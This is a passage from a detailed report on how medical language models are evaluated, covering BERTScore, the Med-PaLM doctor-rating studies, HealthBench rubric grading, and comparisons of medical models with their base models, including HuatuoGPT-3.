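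The most favourable result comes from *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025). On answers to patients' questions, BERTScore's agreement with clinicians was 0.67, higher than the clinicians' average agreement with one another (0.52). On clinical notes it was only 0.25. These figures come from 25 answers and 31 notes, and the 95% confidence intervals are very wide (0.25 to 0.85 for the answers and 0 to 0.64 for the notes). The clinicians rated completeness and clarity as well as accuracy, so even the 0.67 does not measure agreement on medical accuracy alone. In the journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the researchers state that such measures cannot assess medical accuracy or safety.

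BERTScore may also be better at comparing whole systems than single answers. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) reports this for questions about hospital stays, using answers written by clinicians as the reference. This partly supports how Li and colleagues used the measure, since they compared averages over thousands of replies. However, BERTScore helped rank the systems by how well they answered the question, which is not the same as whether their answers were correct.

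Comparing systems by BERTScore can be misleading, because answers can score nearly the same even when experts rate them differently. Yim and colleagues scored doctors' and GPT-4o's answers about wounds against other doctors' answers. The BERTScores were nearly identical, at 0.663 for the doctors and 0.664 for GPT-4o. However, human experts judged 97.5% of the doctors' answers acceptable but gave GPT-4o's answers an average of only 0.863 out of 1.

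BERTScore can also miss false statements. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked seven models to write the conclusions of 81 published reviews of medical research from summaries of the underlying studies. When they reversed the factual claims in the summaries, the models wrote false conclusions. A panel of language models, whose marks the team had checked against those of people with biomedical training, gave Gemini Flash 2.5 an average of 3.16 out of 5 for the conclusions based on the correct summaries and 1.01 for the false ones. Its BERTScore fell only from 0.855 to 0.845. For five of the other six models, BERTScore was slightly higher for the false conclusions. These were research conclusions, not replies to patients, but BERTScore changed so little when the facts were reversed that ChatDoctor's lead of 0.004 is not evidence of better diagnosis.

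*ReEvalMed* (2025) reports that BERTScore has the same weakness when scoring medical reports. It tolerated harmless rewording but did not penalize clinically significant errors enough. Researchers still use the measure, sometimes with a human check. For *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), two final-year medical students marked a sample of short answers as correct or incorrect, whatever their wording, so the team could test whether BERTScore ranked the models in the same order as the students' marks did.

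## Ratings of written answers by doctors and lay people

Google had doctors rate the answers of Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Such ratings check medical content more directly than a similarity score does. Med-PaLM scored close to clinicians on most criteria but gave incorrect or inappropriate information far more often. When doctors compared answers side by side, they usually preferred Med-PaLM 2's to those of other doctors, though its answers were more than twice as long. Most of the questions asked for general health information, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

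### The first Med-PaLM study

Singhal and colleagues randomly selected 140 health questions asked by the public: 100 from HealthSearchQA, 20 from LiveQA and 20 from MedicationQA. Med-PaLM's 40 training examples came from the same three datasets but included none of these questions. Each question received three answers, one from a panel of clinicians, one from Flan-PaLM and one from Med-PaLM.

Nine other clinicians, from the United States, Britain and India, rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Only one clinician rated each answer. To develop the rating form, three clinicians had first rated 25 answers from each question set, and the team rewrote the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. Five people in India with no medical background, again one per answer, rated how helpful each answer was and whether it addressed the question.

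| Judgment | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Omits important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contains information that is wrong or inapplicable for some group (bias) | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
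| Addresses the question, according to lay raters | 90.8% | 94.4% | 95.9% |

These are the figures in the *Nature* version. The preprint's text and tables disagree on several of them, by up to one percentage point.

Raters judged that 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers and 5.7% of the clinicians' could lead to harm. Each figure represents only about eight answers, so the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Med-PaLM's true rate could therefore be about twice the clinicians'.

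The harm ratings are also rough. Raters used a scale, running from no harm to death, that a US health agency designed for reporting incidents during care. Singhal and colleagues note that doctors often disagree about severity even when they know what happened to the patient. Here the raters had to imagine what a reader might do with the answer, so the team treats the ratings as subjective estimates. The bias figures are also limited, because most of the questions were neutral and unlikely to elicit biased answers.

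### Fewer omissions but no fewer errors

About 67 of Flan-PaLM's 140 answers had omissions, compared with about 21 of Med-PaLM's, a drop far too large to attribute to chance. The number of answers with incorrect or inappropriate content rose from about 23 to 26, which could easily be chance. Med-PaLM's medical training therefore did not reduce errors, and there is only weak evidence that it increased them.

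Med-PaLM clearly made more errors than the clinicians, who had incorrect or inappropriate content in only two answers. Med-PaLM's longer answers may explain the small rise in errors from Flan-PaLM, but not the gap with the clinicians. Its median answer was 1.7 times as long as theirs. If errors were spread evenly through the text, clinicians writing at that length would have had errors in about 2.3% of their answers, far below Med-PaLM's 18.7%.

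In an appendix to the preprint, Singhal and colleagues also report how serious the faults were.

| Judgment | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect content of great clinical significance | 8.3% | 10.7% | None |
| Omission of great clinical significance | 19.6% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Could lead to death, life-threatening injury or severe harm | 11.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Whether an error or an omission is worse depends on the question. An answer that left out giant cell arteritis would put the 72-year-old woman with the headache in more danger than one that included it along with an unlikely cause. For someone asking how much of a medicine to take, a wrong number could be worse than a missing detail.

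Raters found incorrect content of great clinical significance in about 15 of Med-PaLM's answers but thought only about eight (5.9%) could lead to harm. The same clinician answered both questions about each answer, so raters considered at least six or seven answers harmless despite a serious error. The 5.9% figure therefore doesn't measure how many answers were medically wrong.

In one of the printed examples, a clinician and Med-PaLM each answered whether stress causes nosebleeds. The clinician explained in two sentences that stress can raise blood pressure, a common cause of nosebleeds. Raters considered this incomplete. Med-PaLM's eight-sentence answer made the same point about blood clotting twice, but it also advised seeing a doctor about frequent nosebleeds.

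### Med-PaLM 2 compared with doctors

For Med-PaLM 2, Google used the same 140 questions and a pool of 15 doctors, three of whom rated each of the model's answers. The ratings of the model's and doctors' answers did not differ statistically significantly on any of the form's 12 questions. According to the preprint by Singhal and colleagues, 91.7% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 92.1% of the doctors' agreed with medical consensus, while 11.9% of the model's and 12.9% of the doctors' lacked important content. The largest gap was in inaccurate or irrelevant information, which raters found in 10.0% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 2.9% of the doctors'.

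The lack of a significant difference does not show that the model was as good as the doctors. In the journal version, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the study was largely too small to detect differences of the size they observed. Even the improvement over the first Med-PaLM was uncertain. The preprint reports significant gains on three of the 12 questions, but none remained significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons in the journal version.

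The team therefore expanded the set to 1,066 questions and had raters compare answers in pairs. A doctor saw two unlabelled answers to the same question in random order and, on each of nine points, chose one or declared a tie. The results for Med-PaLM 2's answers against doctors' answers were as follows.

| Which answer ... | Med-PaLM 2 | Doctor | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects medical consensus | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
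| shows better understanding of the question | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| shows better recall of knowledge | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| shows better reasoning | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
| omits more important information | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| shows more demographic bias | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| could cause more severe harm | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
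| is more likely to cause harm | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |

Med-PaLM 2 did better than the doctors on eight of the nine points. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content. Raters judged that the model's answer had more of it nearly twice as often as they judged that the doctor's did.

When raters judged answers to the 140 questions one at a time, they found that about 92% from each source agreed with medical consensus. The 72.9% for consensus comes from a direct comparison, in which a rater can prefer one of two acceptable answers because of a small difference, so it does not mean that the doctors' answers usually went against consensus. Similarly, raters thought the doctor's answer more likely to cause harm in 44.5% of pairs, yet in the smaller study they rated 97.1% of doctors' answers as having a low likelihood of harm.

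Med-PaLM 2 also beat the first Med-PaLM on eight of the nine points. Raters thought its answer reflected consensus better in 57.3% of pairs and Med-PaLM's in 21.5%. On the ninth point, inaccurate or irrelevant content, the difference was too small to rule out chance. In one published pair, about the best cure for typhoid, Med-PaLM wrote that there is no cure but that antibiotics can treat it. This could mislead a patient, because antibiotics normally cure typhoid. Med-PaLM 2 called antibiotics the best treatment and added advice about fluids and finishing the course.

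Lay raters found 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers extremely helpful, compared with 17.1% of Med-PaLM's. They judged that 89.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers directly addressed the question, compared with 73.6% of Med-PaLM's. But lay raters in the first study had said this of 94.4% of Med-PaLM's answers to the same 140 questions. Lay ratings apparently depend a good deal on who the raters are or how the researchers word the scale, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

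Google also compared Med-PaLM 2 with two general models, GPT-3.5 and a January 2024 version of GPT-4, on the 140 questions. Doctors rated the three models similarly on most points, but judged Med-PaLM 2's answers less likely to cause harm and found no sign of bias in them.

### Questions designed to cause bad answers

The ordinary questions gave the models few chances to fail badly, so the team wrote 240 adversarial questions, designed to draw out harmful or biased answers. Of these, 182 concerned health equity, such as access to care and the effects of living conditions. The other 58 covered a wider range of topics, including drug use, suicide and medical misinformation. Four doctors rated each answer.

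| Judgment | Med-PaLM 2, ordinary questions | Med-PaLM 2, adversarial | Med-PaLM, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with consensus | 91.7% | 76.9% | 58.5% |
| No possible harm | 93.3% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
| No inaccurate or irrelevant content | 90.0% | 84.7% | 65.1% |
| No important omission | 88.1% | 80.8% | 61.4% |

Med-PaLM 2 was much better than its predecessor on these questions, and this time the differences were significant on every criterion. But raters thought 21.4% of its answers could cause some harm, about three times the share for ordinary questions. A low rate of harm on common searches is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a question that contains a false premise or comes from someone in crisis.

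The adversarial results compare only the two models. Without ratings of doctors' answers to the same questions, it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the model's weaknesses and how much from questions that would be hard for anyone to answer well.

### Twenty questions from patient care

The bedside questions were closer to medical practice. Google's collaborators started with 100 questions from the Stanford consultation service and removed those that depended on local hospital data, which left 66. Three clinicians without access to Med-PaLM 2 then chose 20 of these.

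A specialist in the relevant field and a generalist each wrote an answer, with no time limit, and could use any reference works. Med-PaLM 2 answered with chain of retrieval, so it could also consult outside sources. One other specialist and 11 other generalists then ranked the three unlabelled answers to each question by usefulness.

Specialist raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of generalist doctors 65% of the time, while generalist raters preferred each about equally often. Both groups preferred specialists' answers to the model's about 60% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that, as models improve, only highly specialized raters may be able to tell a model's answers from a doctor's.

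The 65% figure is weak evidence that specialists prefer the model's answers. It represents 13 of 20 questions, each rated by one specialist. If specialists had no real preference, they would still choose the model at least 13 times in about 13% of such studies.

Raters also reported whether anything in an answer was incorrect enough to harm a patient. The table gives the number of answers, out of 20, that they considered harmless.

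| Answer written by | Specialist rater saw no harm | At least 9 of 11 generalists saw no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | 17 | 16 |
| Generalist | 19 | 17 |
| Specialist | 18 | 15 |

In the abstract, Singhal and colleagues report that both specialists and generalists rated Med-PaLM 2 "as safe as physician answers". The counts are consistent with this but too small to establish it, since three harmful answers in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. The raters also disagreed about whose answers were safest. Specialists flagged the fewest problems in generalists' answers and the most in the model's, whereas generalists flagged the most in specialists' answers. The team calls this part of the work a pilot.

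### Were the answers better or just longer?

Length is the main reason to doubt that Med-PaLM 2 gave better answers than doctors. On the 140 questions, its median answer had 794 characters, compared with 337.5 for doctors. The longest doctor's answer had 615 characters, so more than half of Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer than anything a doctor wrote. Raters did not know the source of each answer, but they could often have guessed it from the length alone.

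Long answers also have an advantage on several of the nine points in the paired ranking. Raters were asked to judge knowledge recall by whether an answer mentioned relevant or correct facts, and a longer answer can mention more of them and is less likely to omit something. Extra text is a clear disadvantage on only one point, inaccurate or irrelevant content, which is where the doctors did better. Length alone could produce this pattern, although a real difference in quality could also contribute.

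When raters judged answers individually, they found important omissions in 12.9% of the doctors' answers and 11.9% of Med-PaLM 2's. This small difference suggests that much of the additional text in Med-PaLM 2's longer answers was not essential, even if raters liked it when they saw the two answers together.

Singhal and colleagues accept that the length of its answers may have helped Med-PaLM 2, and say that extra detail may be useful in some settings and unnecessary in others. A direct test would limit the model to the length of a typical doctor's answer, or ask doctors for answers of about 800 characters. The paper reports no such test, and outsiders can't run one because Google did not release the model.

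The doctors' task was also unusual. They had no time limit and could look things up, which should have helped them. But they were told only to write for a lay person of average reading ability, with no patient, setting or purpose specified, so they couldn't adapt their advice to a patient's age and history as they might normally do. Singhal and colleagues say this may resemble some real settings, but agree that a specific clinical situation would make a better test.

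The doctors saw no examples of high-scoring or low-scoring answers, while Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 on sample answers to the same kinds of question. Each doctor also wrote only one answer per question. Doctors differ in how they answer, so raters might prefer a model's answer to one doctor's but not to another's. Singhal and colleagues recommend collecting several doctors' answers to each question.

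For diagnosis, the most important limitation is that each exchange ended after one answer. If the woman with the headache asked whether it was serious, a doctor would want to know her age and whether her jaw hurt. Someone who has to answer without asking questions can only list possible causes, and a longer list will probably get a better rating. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that asking for more information may be the better response, and that they did not test this.

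### How far raters agreed

The raters' judgments were subjective, and nobody had formally validated the form. In their defence, Singhal and colleagues report high agreement among the three doctors who rated each answer. They measured it with Randolph's kappa:

κ = (p − 1/c) ÷ (1 − 1/c)

Here p is the share of judgments on which raters agree and c is the number of options. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.8, which the team calls very good, for 10 of the form's 12 questions. It was above 0.6 for the other two, which concern missing and unnecessary content.

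Kappa can be high even when raters can't identify the bad answers. Suppose two doctors each mark 5% of answers as harmful but choose them independently at random. They will agree on 90.5% of the answers, almost always because neither marked the answer. With two options, kappa is (0.905 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.81. The team used this measure because alternatives can be misleading when raters choose one option very rarely. But when most answers are good, high agreement is weak evidence that doctors would agree on which ones are harmful.

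This check of agreement also covered only the answers that doctors rated one at a time. It left out the paired rankings, where each of the 1,066 pairs had a single rating. Those rankings are the main evidence that doctors preferred the model.

### Health equity and the choice of raters

The first Med-PaLM study covered bias with a single question, whether an answer contained anything inaccurate or inapplicable for a particular group. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, used Med-PaLM 2 to develop a more thorough test. They identified six kinds of bias:

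- information that is inaccurate for some groups
- failure to include some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- leaving out social causes of unequal health
- accepting a biased premise in the question
- giving some groups less information or fewer opportunities

An inaccurate answer can lead directly to a missed diagnosis. In one example, an answer about joint health focuses on osteoarthritis and states that young people are not at risk of joint conditions. A young person with inflammatory arthritis might then ignore their symptoms.

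The team assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of adversarial questions with 4,619 examples, including the 182 equity questions from the Med-PaLM 2 study. Doctors, health equity experts and members of the public produced 17,099 ratings. The equity experts found bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to EquityMedQA questions and in 3.0% of its answers to ordinary HealthSearchQA questions. Doctors reported bias at a similar overall rate for EquityMedQA, 14.1%.

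On a mixture of ordinary and adversarial questions, however, doctors reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. The journal version, *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, reports that members of the public found bias more often than either group. Among the public, younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black participants more than white participants. A low rate of reported bias from doctors may therefore reflect the choice of raters as well as the quality of the answers.

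Raters also agreed less than in the Med-PaLM 2 study. Randolph's kappa was generally modest and Krippendorff's alpha generally poor. Alpha adjusts for how often raters use each option, so two doctors who marked answers at random would score about zero. Pfohl and colleagues also applied their method to nine questions from earlier research that tested models for racial misconceptions. Some of Med-PaLM 2's answers repeated known problems, but no more than three of the five raters flagged any one answer. The team concluded that its method may miss some bias.

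Another part of the study used pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as race, sex or location. Doctors reported bias in 12.7% of the pairs written by people, and equity experts in 18.3%. Raters first had to decide whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ. For example, the answers should differ if the woman with the headache is 42 instead of 72, because giant cell arteritis is then much less likely. A change in her income alone should not affect the list of likely diseases, though it might affect the advice on how to get care.

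Pfohl and colleagues caution that their method can't show whether using a model in practice would make health care fairer. That depends on who uses it and what care they can get afterwards.

### Criteria written for each conversation

The Med-PaLM form had the same general questions for every answer, so each rater had to decide what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria that doctors wrote in advance for each conversation. A language model can then check an answer against them. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench as a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries, with a subset of 1,000 especially difficult ones.

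An invented set of criteria for the woman with the headache shows how such grading works.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Names giant cell arteritis as a possible cause | +7 |
| Asks about jaw pain or changes in sight | +5 |
| Advises her to contact a doctor today | +8 |
| States that painkillers are all she needs | −8 |

The score is the points earned divided by the 20 points available. An answer that names giant cell arteritis but tells her to see a doctor only if the pain persists earns 7 points, or 35%. A rater using the Med-PaLM form might have found nothing false in that answer and overlooked its lack of urgency. With written criteria, the grader has to check for urgency. Researchers can also give credit for asking the patient a question, which is often better than listing many causes.

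Automated grading makes it practical to test new models on thousands of conversations and to test the same model repeatedly, which matters because its answers can vary. For the Med-PaLM studies, Google turned off the random choice of words and rated one answer per question, so the results don't show how much worse another answer might have been. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, the leading models' average HealthBench scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and at asking for missing information.

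The survey also reports that GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, outperformed the older GPT-4o at one twenty-fifth of the cost. Both are general models, so the improvement did not depend on separate medical training.

Written criteria do not remove the advantage of long answers. A model that lists 15 causes of headache will probably include giant cell arteritis and earn the points for naming it, even if the patient stops reading before reaching it. Doctors can add a penalty for burying urgent advice, but only if they anticipate the problem when they write the criteria.

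Ren and colleagues found that HealthBench scores depend heavily on the grader, so anyone publishing a score needs to name the grader as well as the model tested. The grader can also make mistakes, so doctors still have to check a sample of its decisions, particularly on criteria about emergencies, where a wrongly awarded point could hide a dangerous answer.

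## Medical models compared with the models they were made from

A medical model's high score may not come from its medical training, because the base model might have scored just as high. Giving both models the same questions shows whether the training helped. Med-PaLM 2's and ChatDoctor's developers did not publish such a test, but other researchers have since compared many open medical models with their base models. Most of those from 2023 and 2024 gained little from the training or got worse, especially on clinical documents, but some newer ones have improved a great deal.

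### What a fair comparison needs

A medical model and the general model it is compared with must share the same base, so that medical training is the only difference between them. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reports that medical models scored higher than general models of the same size on every reasoning dataset in its comparison. One of the pairs was MedAlpaca-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, but MedAlpaca's developers started from the original LLaMA, so that pair's result mixes the effect of medical training with the difference between two generations of LLaMA.

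Each model also needs a prompt that suits it, because the layout of a question can change the score and different models do best with different layouts. Suppose a researcher tries two layouts and gets these invented results:

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 62% | 58% |
| Base model | 55% | 63% |

Medical training appears to add seven points if the researcher tests both models with the layout that suits the medical model, but the medical model scores one point lower than the model it was made from if each gets its better layout.

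The choice of prompt can change which model does better. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical model, with LLaMA-2-70B, the model it was made from. On one question set, the best prompt layouts for the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer". When both models used the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel, it won 54.5% of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none. When each model used the prompt that suited it, Clinical-Camel won none and lost 36.4%.

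Finally, the researcher has to check whether chance could explain the gap. For a test with n questions, the difference in accuracy is

Δ = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − bᵢ)

where mᵢ is 1 if the medical model answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the same for the base model. Jeong and colleagues drew n questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and calculated Δ for that sample. They did this 10,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. If the range included zero, they counted the comparison as a tie.

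Suppose that, on MedQA's 1,273 questions, the medical model correctly answers 100 that the base model gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 75. The medical model then leads by 25 questions, or 2.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.0 points, which includes zero, so even this lead would count as a tie.

### Ten medical models on 22 datasets

Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with their base models. They used 22 text datasets, eight of which contained questions about clinical notes. For each model and dataset, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt layout and sample questions on held-out data, then used the best one in the test. The table gives the medical models' results as percentages of all comparisons.

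| Questions and method | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no sample questions in the prompt | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three sample questions | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no sample questions | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three sample questions | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both models on the task | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
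| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both models on the task | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

The rows on medical knowledge leave out three of the ten models because their developers had trained them on those question sets.

The 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes comes from only 30 comparisons, 17 of them losses, between ten pairs of models on three datasets. Five other datasets were left out because their notes were so long that sample questions would not fit in the prompt. None of the three remaining datasets requires a diagnosis. Two require the model to say what an abbreviation in a clinical note stands for, and the third, MedNLI, requires it to judge whether a statement follows from a sentence in a note, contradicts it or does neither.

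Some of the losses came from the form of the answers. The team normally gave credit only if the model's text matched the right option and no other. When they instead took the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, the loss rate on medical knowledge without sample questions fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and the win rate rose from 9.0% to 16.9%, though most comparisons were still ties. Medical training had apparently made some models worse at answering in the required form without removing much of their knowledge.

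A few models did benefit from medical training. With three sample questions in the prompt, BioMistral-7B won 46.2% of its comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, though its accuracy was fairly low. Med42-v1-70B won most of its comparisons on clinical notes, with or without sample questions. Clinical-Camel won 87.5% of its comparisons on notes without sample questions but none with them. Its base model had no instruction tuning and so may have needed the samples to answer properly.

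The study also suggests why earlier researchers had found larger gains. Jeong and colleagues kept the same models and questions, but used the medical model's best prompt for both models in each comparison and ignored statistical uncertainty. The medical models' win rate on medical knowledge, without sample questions in the prompt, then rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

In the last part of the study, the team fine-tuned both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions. The medical models then scored slightly higher on medical knowledge, by 1.6 percentage points on average, but almost every comparison on clinical notes was a tie. Medical training therefore gave developers a slightly better starting point for a system that answers exam questions. The results might differ with other kinds of fine-tuning, because the team trained only a small set of added weights, not the whole model. All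 the questions had fixed answers, so the study doesn't show whether medical training improves written advice.

### Twelve models on clinical documents

In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than multiple-choice questions. In three of their six tasks, which use short texts, a model completes the MedNLI benchmark, summarizes a patient's question, or lists a patient's problems from part of a clinical note. In the other three, which use long texts, a model answers questions about fictional patient records, explains discharge summaries to patients, or assigns discharge summaries diagnosis codes from a system of more than 70,000.

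Eleven of the 12 medical models scored below their base model on at least one task, but that count includes any model with even one small loss. The averages are more informative. On average, nine of the 12 models did worse than their base model on the short tasks, and seven of the ten that also did the long tasks did worse on those. Four models scored lower on every task. The table shows the change from the base model, in points, for eight of the 12.

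| Medical model | Exam questions | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | +6.1 | −7.1 | Not tested |
| BioMistral-7B | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | +4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | −0.6 | −15.2 | −13.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 |
| Med42-8B | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Med42-70B | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |
| Aloe-8B | +2.2 | −5.9 | −8.7 |

The exam figures come from earlier reports by others. Med42-70B's developers could therefore cite a better exam score, but a hospital using the model to read long records would have done much better with the base model.

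The quality of the base model made a clear difference to whether medical training helped. On the long tasks, the three models that improved all came from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, while the seven that got worse all came from the stronger Llama 3 and 3.1. BioMistral-7B-DARE was the only medical model to improve on all six tasks, but the next general version of Mistral-7B beat it on every one without any medical training.

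The largest drops came from invented answers. One part of the test asks about facts missing from a patient's record, and the correct response is that the record doesn't contain them. Med42-70B's score on this part fell by 79 points. A model that invents such facts might state that the 72-year-old woman with the headache has no jaw pain when nobody had asked her about it. Some models also made up diagnosis codes by counting up from the previous one, and the share of Meditron3-8B's codes that were valid fell by 49 points.

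Dada and colleagues give no confidence intervals with their main results, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but drops this large are not.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing diagnosis by using case challenges from medical journals. OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% on cases from *JAMA*, about the same as its base model's 65%. The smaller OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30% on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 64.3% for its base model. The other two studies also tested OpenBioLLM, and both tested BioMistral, Meditron and Med42. Because of this overlap, the agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence about medical training in general than it would be if each had tested different models.

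### MedGemma with and without source documents

MedGemma is a stronger test of medical training because Google made it from a more recent base model. Ren and colleagues had already found that the 4-billion-parameter version beat its base on exam questions but not on hospital records. Ha and colleagues tested how well models write conclusions for medical reviews, including the 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and its base. In one condition, the models had only the review's title and reasoned step by step without sources. In the others, they also had summaries of medical studies. The table shows the average marks out of 5 given by the language models used as judges.

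| What the model had to work with | MedGemma | Gemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The title only | 2.17 | 1.77 | 0.40 |
| Summaries of all the right studies | 2.72 | 2.58 | 0.14 |
| Search results, five per query | 2.68 | 2.37 | 0.31 |
| Search results, ten per query | 2.46 | 2.31 | 0.15 |

On this task, MedGemma's advantage over Gemma was statistically significant when the models answered from memory (p = 0.004) but not when they were given all the right studies (p = 0.054). Giving Gemma those studies raised its score by 0.81, twice as much as medical training did.

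People with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science also marked the conclusions of 20 of the 81 reviews. When the models wrote from memory, these people gave MedGemma a lead of 0.43, slightly larger than in the automated marking, but with so few reviews the lead was not significant.

MedGemma kept most of its lead with five search results per query. The search covered 25,000 summaries, most of them irrelevant, as they might be in a real search. Medical training may therefore still help a model that has access to sources when those sources are incomplete or irrelevant, but Ha and colleagues report no significance test for this condition.

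### When continued pretraining helps

Models may gain more from medical text in languages where they have seen less of it. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, tested this in German. They had a language model label about 260,000 web documents as medical or not, trained a small classifier on the labels, and used it to pick out 7.3 million medical documents from a much larger collection. They trained three general models on these documents.

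Training on raw text can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. To restore it, the team merged each trained model with its original. Merging combines two sets of weights of the same shape into one that lies between them, without further training.

The merged models did better on four sets of German medical questions. Average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 56.5% for Mistral-7B and from 59.1% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. For the larger Mistral-Small-24B it rose from 71.9% to 74.9%, a gain small enough that chance may explain it.

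Written answers showed the same pattern. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the adapted Qwen2.5-7B won 66% of its comparisons with the original and lost 33%, but the adapted 24-billion-parameter model did worse than its original. Adaptation also made Mistral-7B mix languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12. The small models became wordier, but their answers had fewer contradictions and less overconfidence, according to the same judge.

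In November 2026, the same team's *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* reported tests of eight Qwen models at 18 points during such training. As before, a language model judged the written answers, and exam questions measured knowledge. The judge's ratings reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. With only six models in the comparison, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but other measurements support it. Scores for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, while scores for factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training.

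After a short period of training, a model can sound more like a doctor without knowing much more medicine. A developer who relied on the judge's ratings might stop training too soon and have no way to tell. The team also tested the models on 180 German conversations from HealthBench, and only two of the eight scored higher than they had before training. Those two also had the clearest gains on exam questions.

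### HuatuoGPT-3

The largest recent gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapted general models this way, without the usual first stage of fine-tuning on model answers.

For each question, the model writes eight answers and a program scores them. For an exam question, the score depends on whether the chosen option is right. For an open question, another language model checks the answer against a list of clinical points that it should cover. The usual formula for how strongly each answer counts in training is

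Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

where Rᵢ is the score of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely.

A weak model may write eight bad answers and have nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues therefore added an answer from a stronger "teacher" model, which created two problems of its own:

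- **New facts had almost no effect.** In the standard method, a token's effect on training shrinks with the probability that the model already gives it. A drug name with a probability of 0.001 has about a hundredth of the effect of a word with a probability of 0.1. The team removed this penalty for unlikely tokens in good teacher answers.
- **Old teacher answers held the model back.** Once the model could write better answers itself, training still pulled it towards the teacher's. The team therefore kept a teacher answer only if it scored higher than all eight of the model's own.

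They first tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had only been through pretraining. Its HealthBench score rose from 22.1 to 67.2. Most of that rise can't be credited to medical training, because the starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Alibaba's own finished version, Qwen3-8B, is a general model and scores 45.9. The medically trained model still leads it by a large margin, about 21 points.

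The team then applied the method to two finished general models, with more training data. These are the cleanest comparisons in the paper.

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | HuatuoGPT-3-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | HuatuoGPT-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 31.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 71.4 |
| HealthBench | 43.6 | 67.2 | 55.5 | 70.1 |
| MedBullets, five options | 77.0 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 81.0 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
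| MedXpertQA, text questions | 28.6 | 38.7 | 40.8 | 48.1 |

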